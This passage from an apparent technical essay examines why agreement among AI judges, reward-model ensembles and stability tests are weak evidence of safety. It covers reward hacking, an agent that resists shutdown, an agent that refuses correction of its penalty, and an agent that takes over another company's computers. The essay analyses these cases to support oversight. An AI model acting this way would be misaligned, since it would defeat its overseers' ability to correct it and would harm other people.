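*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human labellers. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Some of the human labels are debatable, but Kohli found about the same number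 of independent votes when the models compared the quality of two responses.

Newer and more accurate models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations to check product labels, and found that the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

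| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 10 open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

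More effective votes do not guarantee better decisions. The mixed panel of eleven had the most effective votes, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5%) than the three frontier models alone (93.3%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

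The effective number of votes can also understate how often all the models fail together. In the earlier example with a shared document, the error correlation is 0.47, so the five models count as 1.7 votes. If they were 1.7 independent models, we would expect a joint failure in $0.1^{1.7}$, or about 2%, of cases, but the true rate is 5%.

Chen found a similar discrepancy in real data. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. These figures overstate the danger for a test based on agreement, because models that all fail may still give different answers, which the test would detect. However, they show that a designer can't estimate the risk of unanimous error from pairwise correlations alone.

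### Ensembles of reward models

Developers ran into the same problem when they used several *reward models* to train one language model. A reward model predicts how much people would like a response, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model. This is called *reward hacking*. One proposed defence was to combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that no response could score too highly on all of them.

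*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this defence with ensembles of five reward models. The members of some ensembles differed from the start of their training, including in the sample of text they learned from. The members of others shared that early training and differed only in random details of the last stage. Each ensemble picked the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its early training, and 90% with one that did not.

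Even the more diverse ensembles did not stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, except those trained for factual accuracy, which became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes. The researchers suggest that training pushed the outputs far from the examples the reward models had learned from, where the models all made the same errors.

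Later work explains why adding members doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ of its own. With $J$ judges, the variance of the error in their average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If both variances are 1, increasing the panel from 5 judges to 100 reduces the total from 1.2 to 1.01, and no panel can bring it below 1. Disagreement between judges depends only on $u$, so it can be low even when the shared error is large. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that training against an ever larger ensemble leads to the best outcome if the reward models are unbiased on average, but to whatever the biased average favours if they share a bias.

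We cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone. Every score is the true quality of a response plus an error. If a response were worse than we thought by some amount, and every judge overrated it by that amount, we would see the same scores. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting such an error requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

Searching for high scores makes shared errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that when the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates is chosen, the upper limit on how much the judges overrate it on average is a constant plus a term that grows as $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that term by 73%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the judgements of several evaluators first improved at school maths problems. With further training, its reward kept rising but its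 accuracy fell, because it had learned faulty reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators approved.

An agent that revises its plan until every perturbed model approves is running the same kind of search. Each revision gives a harmful version another chance to pass, just as each repeated commitment adds risk, so a pass rate measured on first proposals would greatly understate the chance that such an agent eventually gets a harmful plan approved.

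### Agreement as a rule for accepting an agent's revisions

In their agent benchmark, Zhu and colleagues compare an agreement rule with a rule calibrated on real outcomes. A learned world model proposes a revision to an agent's tool call, and the rule decides whether to admit it. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, first for the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and then for the one based on Qwen3-8B.

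| Rule | Revisions admitted | Selective risk | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original call | none | undefined | 63.5%, 74.0% |
| Admit every revision | 100%, 100% | 78.9%, 86.3% | 50.8%, 50.7% |
| Agreement | 83.0%, 80.3% | 67.7%, 78.2% | 80.1%, 81.0% |
| Calibrated rule | 57.6%, 57.5% | 28.2%, 18.2% | 91.6%, 92.0% |

*Selective risk* is the average loss of reliability among admitted revisions. The benchmark's evaluator scores each loss from 0 to 1 relative to the original call. Selective risk is not the share of revisions that did harm, since ten revisions with a loss of 0.5 each have the same selective risk as five with a loss of 1 and five with none. The losses also seem to reflect something other than failed tasks. On one benchmark, the agreement rule had a selective risk of 61.9% with the Llama agent, although 97.2% of the tasks ended correctly.

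The agreement rule was weak because it admitted a revision if the agreement score was at least three sevenths, which is far short of unanimity. The evaluations it compared all came from the same world model, so they shared every systematic error, and comparing them could reveal only random variation. The experiment is therefore evidence against trusting a model merely because its own evaluations agree, but it provides little evidence about unanimity among different models.

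Even this weak rule raised average task success above that of the agent alone. But it lowered success on the function-calling benchmark BFCL v4, from 69.1% to 46.4% with the Llama agent and from 76.4% to 47.8% with the Qwen agent.

For the calibrated rule, Zhu and colleagues set aside 20% of the requests and used their real outcomes to estimate how wrong the world model's predictions could be. Agreement was one input to that estimate, so the rule still uses agreement, but the real outcomes determine how much it counts. Calibration accounts for only part of the rule's lead over the agreement rule. With the Llama agent, the agreement rule gave 80.1% success, while admitting any revision with a positive predicted advantage gave 84.6%. Adding an allowance for random variation raised this to 87.3%, and adding the calibrated error estimate raised it to 91.6%.

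### Making agreement more informative

To make a pass stronger evidence of safety, a designer has to lower the share of harmful actions that pass proportionally more than the share of safe actions that pass.

Different training data can help, as the reward-model ensembles showed, but changes late in training add little. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a judge that differed only in random seed, and adding the second copy to a panel increased the effective number of votes by just 0.11.

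Evidence is mixed on whether models from different families share fewer errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular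 pair is much more useful than knowing which companies made the models.

Using a checker with a different structure can matter more than using one from a different developer, if the new structure brings in different information. In the directory example, a second language model that reads the same file listing may also overlook the backup program. A script that searches the system's scheduled jobs could find it, because the script's errors have different causes.

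Designers can also deliberately construct a rival model in which the proposed action would be harmful, then check whether the evidence rules that model out. In the earlier example, the agent's test passes 60% of harmful actions, and an action that passes has a 6.9% chance of being harmful. If a new rival model blocks 90% of the harmful actions that used to pass and 5% of the safe ones, the chance of harm after a pass falls to 0.8%. If it blocked 90% of both, the chance would stay at 6.9% and the agent would hardly ever act.

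Gorbett and colleagues use a simple type of rival, the opposite claim. If a model accepts that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, also accepts that 61 is greater than 72, one of its answers must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true claim. The check exposes those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false claim and are as consistent as if they were right. An agent could similarly ask each model whether deleting a directory is safe and, separately, whether it would break anything.

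Calibration against outcomes addresses the remaining errors, because it directly measures how often harmful actions pass. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes. For a safety test, the number of harmful examples matters most. If 10 of 100 past proposals were harmful and none of the 10 passed, the true pass rate for harmful actions could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and the chance of harm after a pass as high as 3.1%. Showing that at most 5% of harmful actions pass, at the same confidence level, would take 59 harmful examples, none of which pass, or about 590 proposals if 10% are harmful.

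Designers can collect harmful examples faster by planting them in a test environment, but the planted cases must resemble the real ones. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models both accepted. On familiar types of claim, it ranked a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, it did so 64% to 66% of the time.

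## Can a harmful action be the best one in every model?

Models that share an error can all favour the same harmful action, and in the basic stability test every model uses the same objective. Suppose the agent's penalty for deleting needed files is 100, but the true loss is 1,000. Deleting the directory still passes the test for every $p$ from 0 to 0.04, because the test recalculates each value with the same wrong penalty. At $p = 0.02$ the agent values deleting at 8, while its true value is

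$$10 - 1{,}000 \times 0.02 = -10.$$

With the correct penalty, archiving would be better for any $p$ above about 0.4%.

Better predictions would not prevent this mistake. Even if the agent knew that $p$ was exactly 0.02, deleting would still be the best action according to its objective, which gives too little weight to harm.

Agents have exploited such mistakes in experiments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions one whose reward depended on having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Someone who varied how fast the soil dries would find this choice stable, because the bucket hides the dry tomatoes at any rate of drying. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end.

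A trained agent's objective may also differ from the one its designers wrote down. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Varying the written objective would not have tested the one this agent had learned.

### Varying the objective as well

The obvious remedy is to test altered objectives along with altered world models. If $L$ is the penalty for deleting needed files, deleting beats archiving when $10 - Lp > 6 - 20p$, which means

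$$L < 20 + \frac{4}{p}.$$

| $p$ | Deleting is best for penalties up to |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 820 |
| 0.01 | 420 |
| 0.02 | 220 |
| 0.04 | 120 |

At the agent's estimate of $p = 0.02$, deleting stops being best once the penalty exceeds 220, so a test that tried a penalty of 1,000 would have stopped the agent. Varying $p$ as well makes the test stricter, because a penalty of 121 is enough to change the choice if $p$ is 0.04.

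This works when someone suspects that the penalty is wrong and has a rough idea of how large it could be. If nobody knows where the error lies, a designer might instead try many unrelated objectives and trust an action that is best under most of them. But some actions help with almost any goal, including some that people may need to prevent, such as an agent avoiding shutdown.

### Why most goals favour staying on

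*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) contains the best-known proof of this. The paper keeps the environment fixed, as a Markov decision process, and varies the reward function, which gives each state a number. Reassigning those numbers among the states produces a *permutation* of the reward function. All the permutations of one reward function form its *orbit*.

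In the theorems about single reward functions, action $a$ is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with action $b$, if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions that make only $a$ optimal as reward functions that make only $b$ optimal. Each permuted reward function counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to choose it.

The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every future available after $b$ into a future available after $a$. If a reward function favours $b$, making the same swaps in the rewards produces one that favours $a$. The swaps never turn two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour $a$ as favour $b$. The theorem also requires that the agent cannot reach these futures by a third route.

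For example, suppose shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. If the ten states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal nine times in ten.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* as its average ability to obtain reward across a range of reward functions. If the ten rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an agent that stays on can expect a reward of 0.9, the average maximum of nine draws, while one that shuts down can expect 0.5.

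An action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, one action keeps three destinations open and another keeps only two of them open. The first action gives more power (0.75 compared with 0.67), but it is optimal only a third of the time, because an agent that wants either of the two destinations shared by both actions would take longer to reach it through the first.

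The theorem on shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward, in environments where shutdown is a final state and other lasting outcomes are possible. Pac-Man is one such environment. Avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions over the game's states, although most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

An agent's decision to stay on can therefore look very stable when its goal changes, even though different goals would lead to entirely different actions afterwards. This agent knows its own goal, so unlike the agent at the junction, it knows which continuation to choose. Staying on serves it well, but endangers other people if the goal it then pursues is harmful.

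### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents rarely act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the result depends on what they call *retargetability* rather than on optimality. An agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function used in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

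Suppose that whenever a setting leads the agent to an outcome in set $A$, $n$ permutations of that setting lead it to an outcome in set $B$ instead, and that all the permuted settings are distinct. Then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as settings that favour $A$. In the shutdown example $n$ is 9, so this theorem gives the full nine-to-one ratio, whereas the 2021 theorem guarantees only that at least as many settings favour staying on as favour shutting down.

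Suppose a simplified Pac-Man has three outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple), worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that picks the highest-valued outcome survives in the other four. An agent that ignores the values and picks at random also survives two times in three. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always chooses death, whatever the values, because that agent is not retargetable.

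Greater ability can make an agent more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword several rooms away. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward outside that room could change its behaviour. An algorithm that explores further will go for the sword if the sword is worth more than the key, so swapping the two rewards redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, most reward settings will produce agents that seek power, but do not claim to have proved this about real systems.

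### Do trained agents resemble random ones?

The theorems count reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good one. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the earlier work, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner mainly objected to the post's unrealistic picture of rewards. In training, rewards adjust a network's behaviour, but the trained network need not pursue reward as its goal.

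The argument can also apply to goals that agents learn. Training checks behaviour only in the situations that arise during training, so many different goals can fit the behaviour seen there. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a formal argument that an agent with one of these learned goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but it also describes whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost at all as an open empirical question.

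Thorstad argues that even the original theorems prove less than people have inferred from them. An agent can avoid shutdown without taking control of humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at others' expense. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how a model divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in any of 91 Dreamland states or nine states outside it, entering Dreamland would be optimal for 91% of the ways to assign 100 different rewards to those states. If real agents would behave this way, the problem has an easy solution. If they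 would instead see the 91 states as much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to how they would treat shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. A person who would rather help an old lady than rob her does not have that preference by luck, and adding more possible crimes would not make that person more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects capable agents to learn reasonable values from imperfect training, and cites as evidence that GPT-4o, a language model, refused on moral grounds when asked whether it would infect people with tumours to find a cancer cure faster. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent with tools will do. Still, Thorstad is right that the nine-to-one ratio does not mean a given trained agent has a 90% chance of resisting shutdown.

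The ratio matters more directly for a stability test that varies objectives. A designer who generates objectives by shuffling scores among outcomes creates the kind of set the theorems describe. In the ten-state example, about 90% of those objectives will favour staying on, regardless of how real agents acquire their goals.

### Majority votes and unanimity

The theorems leave room for some objectives to favour shutdown, so a rule that requires every objective to agree may still block the decision to stay on. Whether it does depends on which objectives the designer includes. In the ten-state example, with independent random rewards, the results are:

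| Rule | Result for staying on |
|---|---|
| All arrangements of the ten rewards must agree | fails |
| At least 80% of the arrangements must agree | passes |
| Five randomly chosen objectives must all agree | passes 59% of the time |
| 44 randomly chosen objectives must all agree | passes 1% of the time |

Sampling objectives at random works less well in larger environments. If staying on gives a choice of 999 final states, staying on will be the best option under all 100 randomly sampled objectives about 90% of the time.

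A test that required agreement among all possible objectives would be too strict, because it would block every action, even asking the owner. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires, which may concern the choice itself as well as its results. For instance, the agent might prefer not to take time away from calculating digits of $\pi$. Gallow proves that for any available action, infinitely many possible desires make it better than every alternative. If the agent chooses once among three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

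Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that lead to more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, and has no reason to expect any particular prize to suit it best, it will probably wait. But this tendency doesn't always favour survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Gallow shows that an agent that commits to a complete plan in advance is much more likely to play, other things being equal, because playing leaves more possible plans open.

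Gallow also finds that an agent with random desires will often be more likely to keep them than to change them. This could matter for the agent with the wrong penalty. If someone offered to correct the penalty from 100 to 1,000, the agent would foresee archiving the directory instead of deleting it. At $p = 0.02$ its current objective values archiving 2.4 less than deleting, so by that objective it should refuse the correction. It should also refuse at every other $p$ from 0.005 to 0.04, so refusing passes the stability test over that range. Philosophers disagree about how general such reasoning is. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

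An action can be harmful even if it ranks best under every objective considered. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that if a choice expands that set in every direction, it ranks strictly higher than the alternative under every objective that does not rank all the outcomes equally.

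Suppose an agent is working towards three possible research results, exactly one of which will occur. With its own computers, it can raise the probability of any one result to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. If it also takes over another company's computers, it can reach 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Let $u_1$ be the value of the result the agent likes best, and $u_2$ and $u_3$ the values of the other two. The takeover then raises its expected value by

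$$0.3\left(u_1 - \frac{u_2 + u_3}{2}\right),$$

which is positive unless it values all three equally. Every objective that ranks these results at all therefore favours the takeover. An agent that cared about only one result would even accept a risk of up to 37.5% of ending up with nothing.

This is compatible with Gallow's theorem because the objectives in the example depend only on the research results. Under an objective that also included the loss to the other company, the takeover might not be the best action. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of safety unless at least some of the objectives take the harm into account.

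The share of objectives that favour an action can also depend on what kinds of objective the designer tests. Tarsney compares two forms of power over a list of outcomes. With ten outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving about 8.3% for each of the rest.

| Type of objective | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
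|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Ruling out an outcome wins the vote if most of the objectives in a test are easy to satisfy, while raising an outcome's probability wins if most are hard to satisfy. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Predicting choices from power is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete control over outcomes, because nearly every goal makes such control attractive. It is less useful where many powerful parties limit one another and seeking power has large downsides.

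Gaining free information never reduces an agent's power under Tarsney's definition either. A vote among objectives might therefore support reading the access logs, which is harmless, for much the same reason it supports taking over someone's computers. The vote measures how useful an action is for different goals, and harmful actions can be as useful as harmless ones.

Altered objectives are most informative when they represent specific mistakes the designer could have made. In the directory example, these include a penalty that is ten times too low and an objective that counts another team's losses. Requiring the action to be best under each of these is stricter than taking a majority vote, and it excludes objectives that nobody has reason to consider.

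### Harm that the objective does not score

An objective can also leave out a harm completely. Suppose a second team may need files in the directory, and the objective counts only what happens to the first owner. Let $q$ be the probability that deleting the files costs the second team 500. The true value of deleting is then

$$10 - 100p - 500q,$$

but the agent still calculates $10 - 100p$. Its choice is the same for every $q$ from 0 to 1, so a test that varied $q$ across that whole range would find the deletion perfectly stable. If archiving keeps the files available to both teams, it is really the better action at $p = 0.02$ once $q$ exceeds 0.48%.

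This harm is missing from the agent's objective, whereas the backup program was missing only from its model. The agent may therefore predict the second team's loss perfectly and still ignore it. Shuffling the scores doesn't help if the list of outcomes covers only free disk space and the first owner's files, because none of the resulting objectives includes the second team's work.

Preserving options sometimes prevents side effects that nobody thought to include in the objective. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because doing so would permanently reduce what they can do later. But if a robot's only goal is to cross a room quickly and the vase is in the way, driving through it may still be best whether the floor is slippery or rough.

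A method called *attainable utility preservation* adds a penalty for such effects. Turner, who developed it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, discussed it in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). The agent has other goals besides its main one, and it loses points if an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Breaking the vase can therefore lower the agent's score even if vases aren't part of its main objective.

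This penalty measures changes in what the agent itself could achieve, so it can miss losses to other people. Sending a confidential file to a stranger might do serious harm while leaving the agent as capable as before. Detecting such harm requires a safety standard that covers the people affected. In the directory example, the standard might forbid deletion if the chance that another team needs the files exceeds 0.1% in any model. That rule would stop the agent if the perturbation set included a $q$ of 1%, no matter how highly deletion scored on the objective.

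## Can a decision be stable because the agent ignores its model?

Suppose an agent deletes every directory it finds, regardless of $p$, the probability that someone still needs the files. Its choice stays the same even if the perturbation set runs from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, because it doesn't use its model to choose. An agent that always asks before deleting is just as stable, for the same reason.

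A checker who has the world model can catch an agent that ignores it by working out the best action at each value of $p$. The decision to delete then fails the stability test over the range 0 to 0.10, whatever the agent's habits are. But a language model rarely comes with explicit probabilities, so the checker has to change what the agent reads, for instance by telling it that one in ten such directories turned out to be in use, and see whether it still deletes. If it does, the checker may not be able to tell whether the agent weighed the new figure or ignored it.

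### Image classifiers that miss changes that matter

Researchers met this problem earlier in image classification. Most of them studied networks that are too sensitive, where a change to an image that people would barely notice changes the network's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, where the content of an image changes and the network's answer does not.

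Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns each image into a long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them to assign probabilities to 1,000 classes, and does not use the rest. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. They attributed much of this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to predict the label but not for using the others.

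Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that fixing one failure can cause the other. Suppose we train a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image, where distance measures how much the pixels differ. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. Pixel distance doesn't closely match differences in meaning, so some images farther than $\varepsilon^*$ should still get the original label.

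- If $\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon^*$, the training does not cover those images, and the classifier may get them wrong.
- If $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\varepsilon^*$, the training also covers the nearest image with a different label, and a classifier that fully meets the requirement must get that image wrong.

A distance measure that matched human judgement would remove the conflict. But Tramèr and colleagues show that building one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

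The size of a change in an agent's input doesn't determine whether the right action changes. It may stay the same when hundreds of timestamps in a file listing change, but it changes if one new line shows that a nightly backup uses the directory. An agent that has learned to keep its choice through any ten-line change will not respond to that line.

In experiments on handwritten digits, one classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on at least 87% of test images if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit, trying to turn each digit into another. The classifier agreed with human labellers on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the same label in cases where the label should have changed.

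### Rewarding stability in training

Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes did worse on such edits than classifiers without that training. Tramèr and colleagues then found that the larger the changes a classifier had learned to resist, the less often it agreed with people about the edited digits.

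A developer who rewarded an agent for passing the stability test would create a similar pressure. Suppose that $p$ is 0.02 for 90% of the directories in training and 0.10 for the other 10%. An agent that deletes the first kind and archives the second earns an average of

$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 4 = 7.6,$$

while an agent that deletes everything earns $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 7.2$. Now suppose the developer also shows the agent each directory under both estimates and adds a bonus whenever its choice stays the same. Any bonus above 0.4 makes deleting everything the better policy. The agent that results is perfectly stable across the two estimates, and one in ten of its deletions in the riskier group destroys files that someone needs.

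The developer could instead reward stability only under changes known to be irrelevant. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar by training classifiers on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which still show the same number. These classifiers agreed with people more often about the edited images. But those that were also trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than a classifier with no such training.

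### Agents with corrupted forecasts

Corrupting an agent's forecasts can show whether it depends on them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system that uses a language model as the world model. Before the agent acts, the world model predicts the consequences, judges whether they would break a safety rule and explains why. A gate then allows or blocks the action. If the action is blocked, the agent receives the feedback and proposes a revision, which goes through the same check.

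The tasks were digital workflows with limits on what the agent could access and disclose. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to those limits, and the completion score measures how much of the task it finished. Both run from 0 to 100. The results for an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B were:

| Forecast | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
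| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered completion by 10.49. This change removed the explanation, the numerical risk score and the advice, but kept the world model's yes-or-no judgement of risk. The gate could still block actions that the world model flagged as risky, although the agent was no longer told what was wrong with them. The result therefore does not show that the system ignored its forecasts.

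Inverting the forecast made safe actions appear risky and risky ones appear safe. The safety score rose to 90.1, when it should have fallen if it depended on valid forecasts, and completion collapsed. The most likely explanation is that most proposed actions were harmless, so the gate blocked most of the work and the agent did too little to break many rules. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, inverted forecasts produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

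The safety scores therefore did not depend on valid forecasts, but the system's behaviour clearly responded to them. In a separate experiment without a gate, agents could choose whether to consult the world model. On the digital tasks, 88% to 95% of consultations were followed by a different proposed action, depending on the model. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, and few made the agent safer. The recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%.

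The safety score was also about the same when ordinary forecasts were replaced with more accurate feedback from a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where trying each action showed its actual immediate result. One reason is that a sandbox trial covers only a single step, so it can miss a violation later in the task.

Someone who compared only the safety scores under normal and inverted forecasts would have judged this system stable, although it had almost stopped working. A test of decision stability has to compare the actions themselves.

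### The same answer five times

Developers often check an agent's reliability by asking it the same question repeatedly. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten language models 156 scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Over five trials, the share of scenarios in which a model always made the same decision ranged from 52.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 93.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

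Models that repeated their decisions more often also tended to agree more often with the majority of three human annotators, but the correlation was moderate (0.59) and based on only ten models. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated its decision in 87.8% of scenarios but agreed with the annotators only 58.1% of the time. It chose to act in more than half of the cases where they would have held back. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite repeated its decision less often (76.3%) but had the highest agreement (73.4%). Instability was also a poor indicator of difficult cases, because the models were about as stable when the annotators split two to one as when they were unanimous.

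*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offers an explanation of why newer models are steadier. The researchers asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They repeated each question many times and changed irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Newer GPT models' choices varied less across both the repetitions and the changes, and moved closer to the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens. The researchers suggest that these models increasingly calculate the expected value, which stays the same when the wording changes. Older models came closer to the expected value when they saw all the choices together or wrote out their reasoning, which supports this explanation because both make the calculation easier.

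Other fixed rules can have the same effect. In stories where a bad result triggers a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, models were cautious and their decisions were just as stable. Their decisions were much less stable in stories that left open whether caution was appropriate. The researchers tentatively suggest that stability comes from having a single rule to apply, whichever rule it is.

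An agent that follows a single rule can ignore things that matter. GPT-5.6 Sol treated a sure 9.5 tokens as equal to the gamble whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a person. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious for a person, accepting about 8 tokens in place of the gamble, compared with 9.1 for itself. But Opus 5's answers also varied more when the question stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens compared with 0.03 for Sol. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability. Sol would therefore rank higher on stability, although only Opus 5 took account of who bore the risk. Sol did respond to the sums of money, becoming more cautious as they grew.

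Rewording a prompt, like repeating a trial, does not perturb the world model. For example, writing "2 in 100" instead of "2%" leaves the predicted consequences unchanged. An agent that fails either check is unreliable, but it could pass both and still delete the directory at $p = 0.30$.

### What behaviour reveals about the model

Even if an agent does use a world model, its behaviour may not reveal which one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its usual patients. Its developers then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two different internal models make identical predictions for the usual patients but disagree about the new ones. From the equations in the paper,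 the chances of a good outcome are:

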